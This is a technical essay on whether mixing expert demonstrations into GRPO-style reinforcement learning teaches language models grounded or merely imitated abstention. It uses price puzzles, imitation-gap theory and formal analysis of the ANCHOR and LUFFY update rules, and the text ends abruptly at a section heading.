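# Does mixing expert demonstrations into reinforcement learning teach a language model imitated or grounded honesty?

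## The question and the training methods behind it

Large language models often answer questions that they have no basis for answering. A model that abstains, by replying "Unknown" or "I don't know", is easier to rely on if it does so at the right times. Developers mainly teach this either by giving the model written answers to copy or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and they reward the good ones. Some recent methods combine the two by inserting a demonstration among the answers that the model samples during reinforcement learning. A demonstration is a complete correct answer, including the reasoning, from an expert or a program. Some demonstrations end in "this cannot be determined". From these, the model may learn to check whether the evidence is there, or it may learn only when such a sentence usually appears.

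### A price puzzle and its twin

A puzzle from *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) illustrates the difference. A burger costs $14. Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, three pies cost $12 less than three burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. How much is the BLT? Two burgers cost $28, so three eggs cost $24 and the BLT costs $11. The pies are irrelevant. Without the statement that links eggs to burgers, the BLT appears only in one equation with two unknown prices, so the right reply is "Unknown".

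Suppose that two models both give that reply. The first worked back from the BLT to the eggs and found nothing that fixes the price of an egg. The second was trained on thousands of such puzzles, where the complete ones had four statements and the cut ones had three, and it now replies "Unknown" to any puzzle with three statements. The second model is hypothetical, but the cue is realistic. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) prints two sample puzzles from its price dataset, and the answerable one has 15 statements while the unanswerable one has 14.

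Two more edits pull the models apart.

| Puzzle | Statements | Correct reply | Model that traces the chain | Model that counts statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 11 dollars | 11 dollars | Some price |
| Egg statement deleted | 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pie statement deleted | 3 | 11 dollars | 11 dollars | Unknown |
| Egg statement deleted, irrelevant dish added | 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Some price |

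Abstention is imitated when the model abstains because of features that merely accompanied abstention in training, such as a question's format, topic or length. It is grounded when it depends on the evidence, so the reply changes if someone adds or removes a statement that decides the answer, but not if they only reword, reorder or pad the puzzle. Both definitions predict how edits affect the reply, so a single correct "Unknown" supports neither.

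Testing whether a model's honesty is imitated or grounded requires pairs of questions, one answerable and one unanswerable, that differ only in the deciding piece of evidence. Many older test sets lack these pairs. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that sets such as SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware contain unanswerable questions with no answerable counterpart. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are speculative, subjective, or about matters without scientific consensus, so a model could do well on them by abstaining whenever a question sounds philosophical.

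Real models mostly fall somewhere between the two extremes. In *CLADE* (2026), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read a page and then answered a factual question. Some pages contained no information about the answer, and others named only the broader family it belongs to, so neither kind supported an exact answer. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions with the first kind of page and 55.3% with the second. The family-only questions were harder to begin with, but a gap remains when the results are compared with those of the same models reading no page. The uninformative page raised abstention by 28.5 points and the family-only page by 14.7. These models do respond to missing evidence, but about half as much when the page contains something that resembles an answer.

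The wording of a prior claim can itself change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared several ways of stating such a claim, separately for neutral and for partial evidence. With neutral evidence, a confident earlier turn by the assistant lowered the abstention rate of Google's Gemma by 31.9 points compared with no hint, and a user who insisted on the claim raised the rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss by 41.3 points. The second figure is harder to interpret because an insistent user is in effect asking for confirmation, and the graders counted "I can't confirm that" as abstention.

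A model can also be grounded on one task but not another. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, models that answered mathematics problems with missing information more accurately also abstained better on them, but on questions about events after their training data ended, more accurate models abstained worse. Being able to trace a chain also doesn't guarantee that a model will do so. With the longest chains in Ouyang's test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 84% of the complete puzzles but recognised only 39% of the cut ones.

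### What the prompt contains and what the model knows

In the price puzzle, the prompt contains all the evidence, so the correct reply is the same for every model. The program that generated the puzzle can work out whether the chain reaches the BLT and write out the reasoning. A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" has an answer, but whether a model should offer one depends on what it retained from training. Liu and colleagues count both cases as part of honesty but restrict their experiment to evidence in the prompt, which separates reasoning from recall. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, distinguishes what a particular model doesn't know from what no human knows. "I don't know" suits every model when no human knows the answer, but only some models when the answer is known.

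That makes honest ignorance awkward to demonstrate. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compare it with harmlessness. People decide which replies are harmful, but which questions a model can answer depends on the model's own state. Researchers can't look that state up, so they estimate it by sampling several answers per question, counting the correct ones and choosing a cut-off. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers and by default counted a question as known only if all ten were right. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 and counted a question as unknown only if all of them were wrong. A question that a model gets right half the time would therefore get the label "I don't know" under the first rule and a normal answer under the second.

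Cheng and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on "I don't know" examples that matched its own knowledge, and then on examples that matched other models' knowledge. It either answered correctly or rightly declined on 74.75% of test questions with its own labels, 69.0% with labels from Mistral-7B, and 61.9% with labels from Baichuan2-7B. Part of the drop came from the larger number of "I don't know" labels based on other models' knowledge, which pushed the model towards refusing in general. But, as one would expect from badly fitted demonstrations, refusals of questions the model could have answered rose from 19.2% of the test set to 36.4% with the Baichuan labels. Yang and colleagues measure this problem, called over-abstention, as the share of previously correct answers that training turns into refusals.

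*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that models differ less in which facts they don't know than in which facts they know. The study tested five models on 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia and measured overlap as the number of facts two sets share divided by the number in either set. Between model families, the sets of unknown facts overlapped by 0.75 to 0.91, and the sets of known facts by only 0.16 to 0.61. An expert could therefore write "I don't know" for a very obscure fact and be right about most models, largely because every model failed on at least two thirds of the facts in each language. The mismatch matters for facts that one model has learned and another has not. Even a correct estimate of what a model knows doesn't show whether it will admit ignorance. Llama-3.1 expressed ignorance on 51.5% of the facts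 it didn't know when the question was in Arabic, but on only 5.0% when it was in English.

An experimenter also can't delete a fact from a model as cleanly as a sentence about eggs from a prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead examined how abstention on 1,000 answerable questions related to the model's confidence, controlling for difficulty and for numerical summaries of each question's meaning and structure. If those summaries predicted abstention and confidence did not, that would point to imitation.

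### Supervised fine-tuning

Both training methods treat the model as a policy: a rule that gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, takes a question $x$ and a demonstration $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

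Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Training raises the probability of every token in the demonstration, given the question and the tokens before it. For the cut BLT puzzle, it raises the probability of the sentences about one equation and two unknowns, and then of "Unknown". The formula doesn't compare the demonstration with a bad answer. It also rewards a correct prediction of "Unknown" equally whether the policy bases it on the missing equation or on the number of statements.

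Opinions differ on how much the reasoning in a demonstration helps. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, claim that training on long worked solutions compels a model to absorb their causal structure "rather than exploiting surface-level correlations". This has some merit, because a model can't predict which dish the next step should deal with from a count of statements alone. But the same survey says standard SFT can overfit severely and generalise poorly, and nothing in the loss forces a model to learn causal structure instead of surface correlations.

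Demonstrations are off-policy data, which means they come from a source other than the policy being trained. On-policy data are the policy's own samples. The distinction matters because a deployed model continues from its own text. If it makes a mistake in the second step of a puzzle, it has to continue from a situation that flawless demonstrations never covered. This weakness of training on demonstrations is known as exposure bias.

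### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts. The version that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes as follows:

1. The current policy answers each question in a batch several times, say eight. Each complete answer is a rollout.
2. A checking program or a reward model gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
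3. The algorithm converts the eight rewards into advantages, which measure how far each rollout lies above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

4. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The next round samples from the new policy.

If two of the eight rollouts are right and receive a reward of 1, and the other six are wrong and receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a rollout that traced the chain to a gap gets the same advantage as one that counted statements, provided both end in "Unknown".

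The policy changes while it learns from a batch of rollouts, so GRPO also uses an importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. GRPO multiplies the advantage by this ratio and clips the result. Liu and colleagues set the clipping range at 0.2, so once a token in a good rollout has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling, that rollout stops raising the token's probability.

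If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator and every advantage is zero. (Implementations such as the one in *F-GRPO* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that a group adds nothing when its rewards have no spread, however many of its answers were wrong. Some versions of GRPO include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which still applies but carries no information about the question.

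This happens constantly with hard questions. If a model solves a puzzle once in a hundred attempts, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 92% of the time, and it would take about 69 rollouts to have an even chance of at least one success. The policy can also get stuck abstaining, because when all eight rollouts answer "Unknown" to a solvable puzzle, they are equally wrong and nothing pushes the policy towards solving it.

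There are several ways to handle this problem. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) addresses how to divide a budget of rollouts between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This avoids empty updates, but the model learns nothing from the hardest questions.

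Adding one correct demonstration from an outside source to seven failed rollouts makes the rewards differ again, so the demonstration gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds solutions from a stronger model in this way, and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduces it with the same seven-to-one split. Liu and colleagues add one program-written solution to five rollouts. The demonstration influences training most while the model's own rollouts fail, and less as they begin to succeed.

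The reward can also distinguish abstention from error. Wei and colleagues use a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only if the guess is right more than half the time. Their binary alternative gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. If a group contains only one abstention and one wrong answer, the binary reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from comparing them, whereas the ternary reward favours the abstention.

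### Three training orders

SFT can be used alone, but then the model never learns from its own failures. More often, it serves as a "cold start" before reinforcement learning. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) describes this sequence as the convention, and cites findings that it doesn't consistently beat reinforcement learning alone, because the first stage can disrupt established behaviour or cause overfitting. In abstention training, for example, SFT could leave a model that replies "Unknown" to every puzzle. All the responses in a group would then earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning would have no signal to correct the model.

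Mixed-policy training puts demonstrations and the model's own rollouts into the same reinforcement-learning updates. LUFFY and ANCHOR, the method from Liu and colleagues, both place the demonstration inside the group. Related methods add a separate SFT loss, or use SFT for questions on which all the model's attempts fail and reinforcement learning for the rest. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) traces such joint training to a shared worry that a hard switch between stages is brittle, because demonstrations supply behaviour that the model might never find by itself and reinforcement learning refines behaviour in the situations that the model encounters. Liu and colleagues compared all three orders on their puzzles, and the mixed one performed best. In those puzzles, the demonstrator and the learner saw the same statements. A demonstrator who writes from knowledge that the learner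 lacks creates a further problem, the imitation gap.

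## What imitation theory predicts when demonstrator and learner know different things

When a demonstrator has information that the learner can't see, the learner copies the demonstrator's average behaviour given what it can see. Suppose a doctor prescribes one drug to half of her patients and another to the rest, depending on a blood test. A learner that sees everything about the patients except the test result can match her overall rates exactly and still give half the patients the wrong drug. More examples won't help, because none of them includes the test result. A language model is in a similar position when it learns to abstain by copying someone whose knowledge differs from its own.

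### Why log loss produces an average

Consider one decision, such as whether to name an author or write "I don't know". Let $z$ stand for what the learner can use, $h$ for information that only the demonstrator has, and $d(a \mid z,h)$ for the probability that the demonstrator gives reply $a$. The learner's policy $p(a \mid z)$ can't depend on $h$. Averaged over many demonstrations, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

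$$-\mathbb{E}_{h \mid z}\sum_a d(a \mid z,h)\log p(a \mid z) \;=\; -\sum_a \bar d(a \mid z)\log p(a \mid z), \qquad \bar d(a \mid z)=\mathbb{E}_{h \mid z}\big[d(a \mid z,h)\big].$$

The term $\log p(a \mid z)$ doesn't contain $h$, so averaging over $h$ changes only the demonstrator's probabilities. The learner's loss is therefore the same as if it were copying $\bar d$, a demonstrator who doesn't know $h$ and gives each reply at the real demonstrator's average rate. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the best possible learner has $p = \bar d$.

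Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this for agents in general in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, and call the difference between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among several doors. Suppose there are four. One gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code, which the agent has to discover by trial and error. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen anew each round, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The demonstrator knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A learner without that knowledge copies the demonstrator's average behavior, so it opens one of the three doors at random and gets an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67 per round. With $N$ doors, the average is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which approaches −2 as $N$ grows.

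The learner never tries the coded door because the demonstrator had no reason to. Abstention is like that door because it offers a modest reward that suits someone without the information, and a demonstrator who knows every answer never abstains. Weihs and colleagues add that reinforcement learning after such imitation does worse than reinforcement learning alone, since the agent has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance. Abstention is easier to find by chance than a long code, but it still has to appear in a rollout before a reward can reinforce it.

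*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a version for language models in which one model plays both roles. As the student, it sees a mathematics problem and samples a solution. As the teacher, it also sees a reference solution and assigns probabilities to each next token of the student's text, which the student then learns to match. The best student again matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the references the teacher might have seen. No change to the student can remove the remaining loss, which equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's token and the reference, or how much seeing the reference would improve a prediction of that token. The loss remains even though the student writes all the text, so on-policy data alone doesn't close the gap. In the experiments, the teacher rescued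 77% of the smallest model's failed attempts, while the student rescued 37%.

Both proofs assume that the learner can represent the average and that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. A large language model can usually represent the average, but fine-tuning usually stops short of the minimum and starts from a model that already has learned behaviors. The result therefore gives the direction in which demonstrations move a model, but a short training run may not bring it all the way to the average.

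### A demonstrator who abstains on 30% of questions

Suppose a demonstrator abstains on 30% of questions and the learner knows the answers to half of all questions. Assume the demonstrator's abstentions are independent of what the learner knows, and the learner is always right when it knows and always wrong when it guesses. By the averaging result, the learner abstains on 30% of the questions it knows and 30% of those it doesn't. It therefore abstains on 15% of all questions despite knowing the answer, rightly abstains on another 15%, answers 35% correctly, and answers 35% wrongly.

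Better self-knowledge wouldn't change this, because the demonstrator abstained on 30% of the questions whose answers the learner knew and on 30% of the others. Even a learner that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would get the lowest loss by ignoring the difference.

| Learner's behaviour | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstains, doesn't know | Abstains, knows | Mean ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
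| Never abstains | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Copies the demonstrator, independent knowledge | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Copies the demonstrator, overlapping knowledge | 45% | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.20 |
| Abstains exactly when it doesn't know | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |

With a ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, the copying learner scores no better than one that never abstains. But independence is a harsh assumption, because Aijaz and colleagues found that many of the obscure facts one model doesn't know are also unknown to others. In the row for overlapping knowledge, the demonstrator abstains on half of the questions the learner doesn't know and a tenth of those it knows. The overall abstention rate is still 30%, but the learner can now lower its loss by using any signal it has of what it knows.

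These figures assume that the model samples from its probabilities, but many deployed models choose the most likely token at each step. If every answer begins with "The author is", the model chooses between that opening at 70% and "I don't know" at 30%, so it never abstains. It can do much better if answers are bare names. For a novel it doesn't know, the learner spreads its 70% over many names, so "I don't know" can be the most likely single reply. It abstains whenever its best guess has less than a 3 in 7 chance of being the demonstrator's answer. Copying can therefore produce abstention that depends on the model's confidence, but the demonstrator's abstention rate and the format of the replies set the threshold.

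In reinforcement learning on the learner's own rollouts, by contrast, the reward depends on whether the learner's answers are right. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the ternary reward for answering averages $q - (1-q) = 2q-1$, against 0 for abstaining. On average, answering earns 0.8 at $q = 0.9$ and loses 0.6 at $q = 0.2$. Because $q$ depends on the learner's knowledge and not the demonstrator's, two models with different knowledge get different training signals from the same question.

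Reward training also averages over questions that the learner can't tell apart. If the learner only distinguishes topics, its best policy is to answer on topics where it is usually right and abstain on the rest. That would be imitated abstention in the sense used here, even though nothing was demonstrated. Unlike imitation, however, reward training averages the learner's own accuracy, so a learner with a better sense of what it knows can earn more reward by using it.

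### Knowing less and knowing more

A mismatch in knowledge causes errors in both directions. When the learner knows less than the demonstrator, it becomes overconfident. The average can be written as

$$\bar d(a \mid z)=\sum_h P(h \mid z)\,d(a \mid z,h),$$

so sampling from it is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ at random and then acting as if one had observed it. A model that copies well-read people and doesn't know who wrote a novel will pick a plausible author and state the name as firmly as someone who has seen the cover. The reply carries no sign that the name was a guess.

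When the learner knows more than the demonstrator, imitation leads it to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer, or to look up facts it already knows. This is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, but it wastes effort and can make a model look less capable than it is. The same model can make both errors if its demonstrator knew more than it does about medicine and less about football.

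The gap can also come from ability. Suppose demonstrators can pay a small fee to use a calculator and are better at mental arithmetic than the learner. The learner sees the same sums but will use the calculator too rarely, because it copies a rate that suited the demonstrators' greater skill.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, describe this averaging in terms of calibration. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. It can be calibrated while ignoring parts of its input, as long as it averages correctly over the cases it doesn't distinguish. A forecast of 50% heads may mean that a coin is fair, or that the model can't tell which way a biased coin leans. Likewise, the learner above predicts the demonstrator's abstentions with calibrated probabilities, but its 30% carries no information about what the learner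 itself knows.

Their remedy is to train on two independent expert replies to each question and let the model see one while it predicts the other. If seeing the first reply improves the prediction, the model was missing something. Suppose the model gives abstention a probability of 0.3, and the demonstrator's hidden knowledge fully determines whether to abstain. After seeing one abstention, the model should raise its probability of a second to 1, and their measure of missing knowledge comes to 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. If demonstrators instead abstained at random 30% of the time, the measure would be zero. The method worked on ambiguous images, synthetic language tasks and small navigation tasks. However, it needs a second reply to every question, and it detects what the model doesn't know about the expert's replies, which may differ from the facts.

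### Price puzzles and factual recall

When the prompt contains all the relevant information, the demonstrator and the learner have the same information. This is true of the price puzzles, so there is no $h$ to average over, and a perfect copy of the demonstrator abstains exactly when the chain breaks.

The learner must still be able to use the information. If the demonstration were just "Unknown", the model would have to find the missing link before writing its first word, and it would average the demonstrated answers across puzzles it couldn't tell apart by then. Written reasoning divides the search into small steps that the model may be able to copy. Even then, a surface cue such as the number of statements can fit the demonstrations equally well. In theory, then, demonstrations can teach grounded abstention on deductive puzzles, but they aren't guaranteed to.

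In factual recall, $h$ is whatever the demonstrator remembers and the learner doesn't. No one can write out everything an expert brings to an open question, and if the prompt omits something, the model guesses without indicating that it is guessing. Reading comprehension is an intermediate case, where the remedy works if the demonstrators answer only from the passage.

For recall, the alternative is to label examples by what the learner itself knows, so that abstention in the demonstrations depends on something the learner has access to. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-2 did best with labels that matched its own knowledge. The learner must still have a usable signal of what it knows, and the labels go out of date if training changes that knowledge.

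Developers can also limit imitation to cases where the student has enough information to copy the teacher. Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary policy to predict the teacher's actions from the student's observations. Their method gives more weight to imitation where those predictions are accurate and more weight to reward where they are not. Across 13 tasks in gridworlds and simulators, it outperformed imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and fixed combinations of the two. In abstention training, the same principle would favour demonstrations for puzzles and reward for recall questions.

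*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) instead limits how the teacher uses its hidden information. The teacher corrects a language-model agent in a text-based household game and knows where every object is, but is instructed not to reveal this. For example, it should suggest checking the places where mugs are usually found rather than walk straight to the mug. Success was 73.1% with minimal use of the hidden information, 91% with a moderate amount and 5.2% with too much. The paper's theorem explains this trade-off by showing that the student's shortfall grows with the distance between the teacher's actions and the best actions available to someone without the hidden information. An expert who writes abstention examples could likewise answer only what the learner could be expected to know, but this again requires estimating the learner's knowledge.

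### Errors over long answers

The imitation gap can arise in a single decision. A worked solution contains hundreds of tokens, and each one is another chance to depart from the demonstration. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound. If a learner disagrees with the expert at a rate $\epsilon$ in situations that the expert visits, then over $T$ steps

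$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is total cost and each step costs between 0 and 1. The square reflects exposure bias: after one mistake, the learner may err at every remaining step. Some tasks do behave this badly. In a sequence-prediction example that they cite, an error rate of 1% given correct earlier outputs leads to about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if mistakes didn't spread.

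The DAgger algorithm lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds those replies to the data and retrains. The extra cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can recover quickly, but it can be as large as $T$ if one mistake ruins the whole task, and then the advantage disappears. For a language model, the size of $u$ depends on whether the expert would notice a wrong price in the middle of a solution and correct it.

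*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* showed that plain copying need not suffer from length at all. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses log loss over complete demonstrations. With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the learned distribution over whole answers satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(\text{learner},\text{expert}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

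Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Length doesn't appear in the bound. If each answer earns a total reward between 0 and 1, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most $D_H$. The classical bound takes the error rate per step as given and allows for the worst consequences, whereas this one concerns how many complete demonstrations the learner needs.

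A language model meets some of the conditions. A grader usually gives one bounded reward for the whole answer, and the model uses the same parameters at every position, so $\Pi$ doesn't have to grow with length. The hardest condition to meet is that $\Pi$ includes the expert's policy. This is plausible for price puzzles if the model can carry out each step. For factual recall, $\Pi$ would need a policy for every combination of facts that the expert might know, and the bound would be useless unless the demonstrations taught those facts.

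In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases in which that condition fails. Some available policy lies within a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert at any length $H$, but minimizing log loss selects one whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 H$ until it reaches a constant. Any method that adds up separate losses for each token has the same worst-case dependence on length, including methods that query the expert during training. Another estimator avoids the problem in principle but is impractical to compute. These are worst cases, so the error won't necessarily grow with length whenever the condition fails, but the length-free guarantee can't be assumed for a small model that copies a much stronger one.

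### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The length-free result also assumes that the demonstrations come from the expert whose performance the learner is meant to match. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who takes a corrupted action with probability $\eta$ at each step. In the worst case, a learner that has only recorded demonstrations needs roughly $(1-\eta)^{-H}$ times as much data to match the clean expert, where $H$ is the number of steps. At a noise rate of 1% per token, that factor is about 2.7 for a 100-token answer and about 23,000 for a 1,000-token answer. Long recordings almost always contain a mistake, so they provide little information about what a clean expert would do near the end.

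On-policy imitation largely avoids this. The learner writes the answer itself, and the noisy expert only suggests the next action at each point, so one bad suggestion doesn't spoil the text that follows. Repeated queries reveal the right action, and the data needed grows polynomially with length. This result assumes that the expert's clean policy is among the learner's candidates and that the learner knows the noise rate and the distribution of the mistakes. For unknown noise, Sriraman and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on length. It applies if the expert's clean action is always the same in a given situation and the noise is limited and not too concentrated on any one wrong action.

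They also trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 with written intermediate steps. With clean demonstrations, the models learned fastest from supervised fine-tuning. With 20% noise, where every token after the first error was also corrupt, fine-tuned models learned nothing even after more than a million expert interactions, while models trained with the new on-policy methods reached perfect accuracy. In a second experiment, a 270-million-parameter Gemma model learned school mathematics from a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. On-policy methods beat fine-tuning even with the ordinary teacher. When they raised the teacher's sampling temperature until it solved nothing, only one of the new methods still made progress.

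A program that writes price-puzzle solutions makes no random mistakes, so this theory gives no reason to expect trouble from its demonstrations. People and language models do make mistakes, and the theory's assumptions about this noise are hard to check. A human expert's errors tend to cluster around particular misconceptions, and the guarantee for unknown noise holds only if such clustering is limited.

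### When a learner can discover the hidden information

Acting sometimes reveals information that was hidden from the learner. A learner that has only copied experts can still fail to use this information, because it treats its own guesses as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so after writing the guess, the model continues as if Maxwell really were the author.

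Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study this in a game with five levers. One lever is correct for the whole episode, and the expert knows which. The learner sees the expert's pulls and noisy feedback after each one. When the learner plays, it has to work out which lever $c$ is correct from the history so far. A learner trained on recordings effectively computes

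$$P(c \mid \text{history}) \propto P(c)\prod_i \pi^E(a_i \mid c)\,P(o_i \mid a_i,c),$$

where $a_i$ is a pull, $o_i$ is the feedback and $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. The factor $\pi^E(a_i \mid c)$ belongs there when the expert made the pulls, but not when the learner did. On-policy training removes it.

The effect can be large. Suppose that the expert pulls the correct lever 99% of the time and the feedback is right 90% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback. Based on the feedback alone, any other given lever is 9 times as likely to be correct as the one it pulled. But an expert would be 396 times as likely to pull the learner's lever if that lever were correct than if the other one were. A learner that treats its own pull as the expert's therefore calculates that its lever is 44 times as likely to be correct as the other. It pulls the lever again,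 and its false confidence grows. In such settings, Swamy and colleagues found that the off-policy learner repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right in only a fifth of episodes, even after 2,000 pulls. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

Under the paper's general theorem, on-policy imitation can match the expert's average reward in the long run, even if it starts badly. With off-policy imitation, early errors can keep adding to the loss. The guarantee has several conditions, which are a better fit for an agent that can search for evidence than for a model that answers from memory.

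| Condition | One question, answered from memory | Agent that can search |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden information stays fixed | Yes | Usually |
| The history eventually reveals it | No, unless further thought brings back a stored fact | Often |
| The expert could recover from the learner's mistakes | Not after a final answer | Yes, after a poor search |
| Performance counts as an average over a long episode | No, one answer gets one grade | Only partly |
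| The learner can represent a policy that eventually matches the expert | Only if it has the fact | Plausible |

Retraining on a model's own actions can also remove the false evidence without an expert. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining, conditioned on success, leads to an optimal policy in the limit. Their proof concerns a finite environment with a success-or-failure reward, and their experiments used simple games. Such training can teach a model not to treat its own guess about Maxwell as evidence, but it doesn't give the model the knowledge of who wrote the paper.

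Mixed-policy training meets only some of the requirements for these guarantees. The model learns from its own rollouts, but the demonstrator supplies a complete solution in advance and doesn't advise on the model's partial answers. The model's own text therefore receives only a reward, and the details of the update determine how much that reward counts relative to the demonstration.

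## What an inserted demonstration does to the update

Putting a demonstration into a GRPO group adds a term to the update that resembles supervised fine-tuning. The term's weight depends on how well the model's own rollouts did, and its effect on each token depends on the denominator of the importance ratio. ANCHOR and LUFFY use different denominators.

### The extra term in ANCHOR

For each token of each answer, GRPO maximises

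$$\min\big(w_t A,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage, $w_t$ is the token's importance ratio and $\epsilon$ is the clipping range. It averages this over the tokens of an answer and then over the $G$ answers in the group. Now let one of those answers be a demonstration $y^\star$ with $|y^\star|$ tokens and a positive advantage $A^\star$. Its contribution to the gradient follows in three steps:

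1. While $w_t$ is at most $1+\epsilon$, the smaller of the two expressions is $w_t A^\star$. Above that, it is the constant $(1+\epsilon)A^\star$, which has no gradient.
2. Only the numerator of the ratio depends on the parameters being trained. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so $\nabla_\theta w_t = w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$.
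3. Averaging over tokens and answers gives

$$\frac{A^\star}{G\,|y^\star|}\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star_t\mid x,y^\star_{<t}),\qquad \alpha_t=\begin{cases}w_t & \text{if } w_t\le 1+\epsilon,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is Proposition 1 of Liu and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstration, averaged over its tokens, would give the same sum without $\alpha_t$ and the factor $A^\star/G$. So the demonstration contributes an ordinary fine-tuning gradient, multiplied by its advantage, divided by the group size, and adjusted at each token by $\alpha_t$.

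ANCHOR's importance ratio doesn't correct for the demonstration having come from another source. That correction would require dividing by the text's probability under the source that wrote it. ANCHOR instead divides by its probability under the old policy, as if the model had sampled it. At the first update after sampling, the old and current policies are identical, so every ratio is 1, whatever the text. After that, the ratio only measures how much the policy has changed since the batch began. Liu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 questions into mini-batches of 64, so up to 15 updates can come before the one that uses a given demonstration.

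Clipping still matters for a stock phrase that starts out rare and appears in many demonstrations. Once earlier mini-batches have made the phrase more than 20% likelier, clipping can stop the demonstrations from raising its probability further. Clipping never affects a token with a probability of 90%, because a 20% increase would take the probability above 100%.

### A group of one

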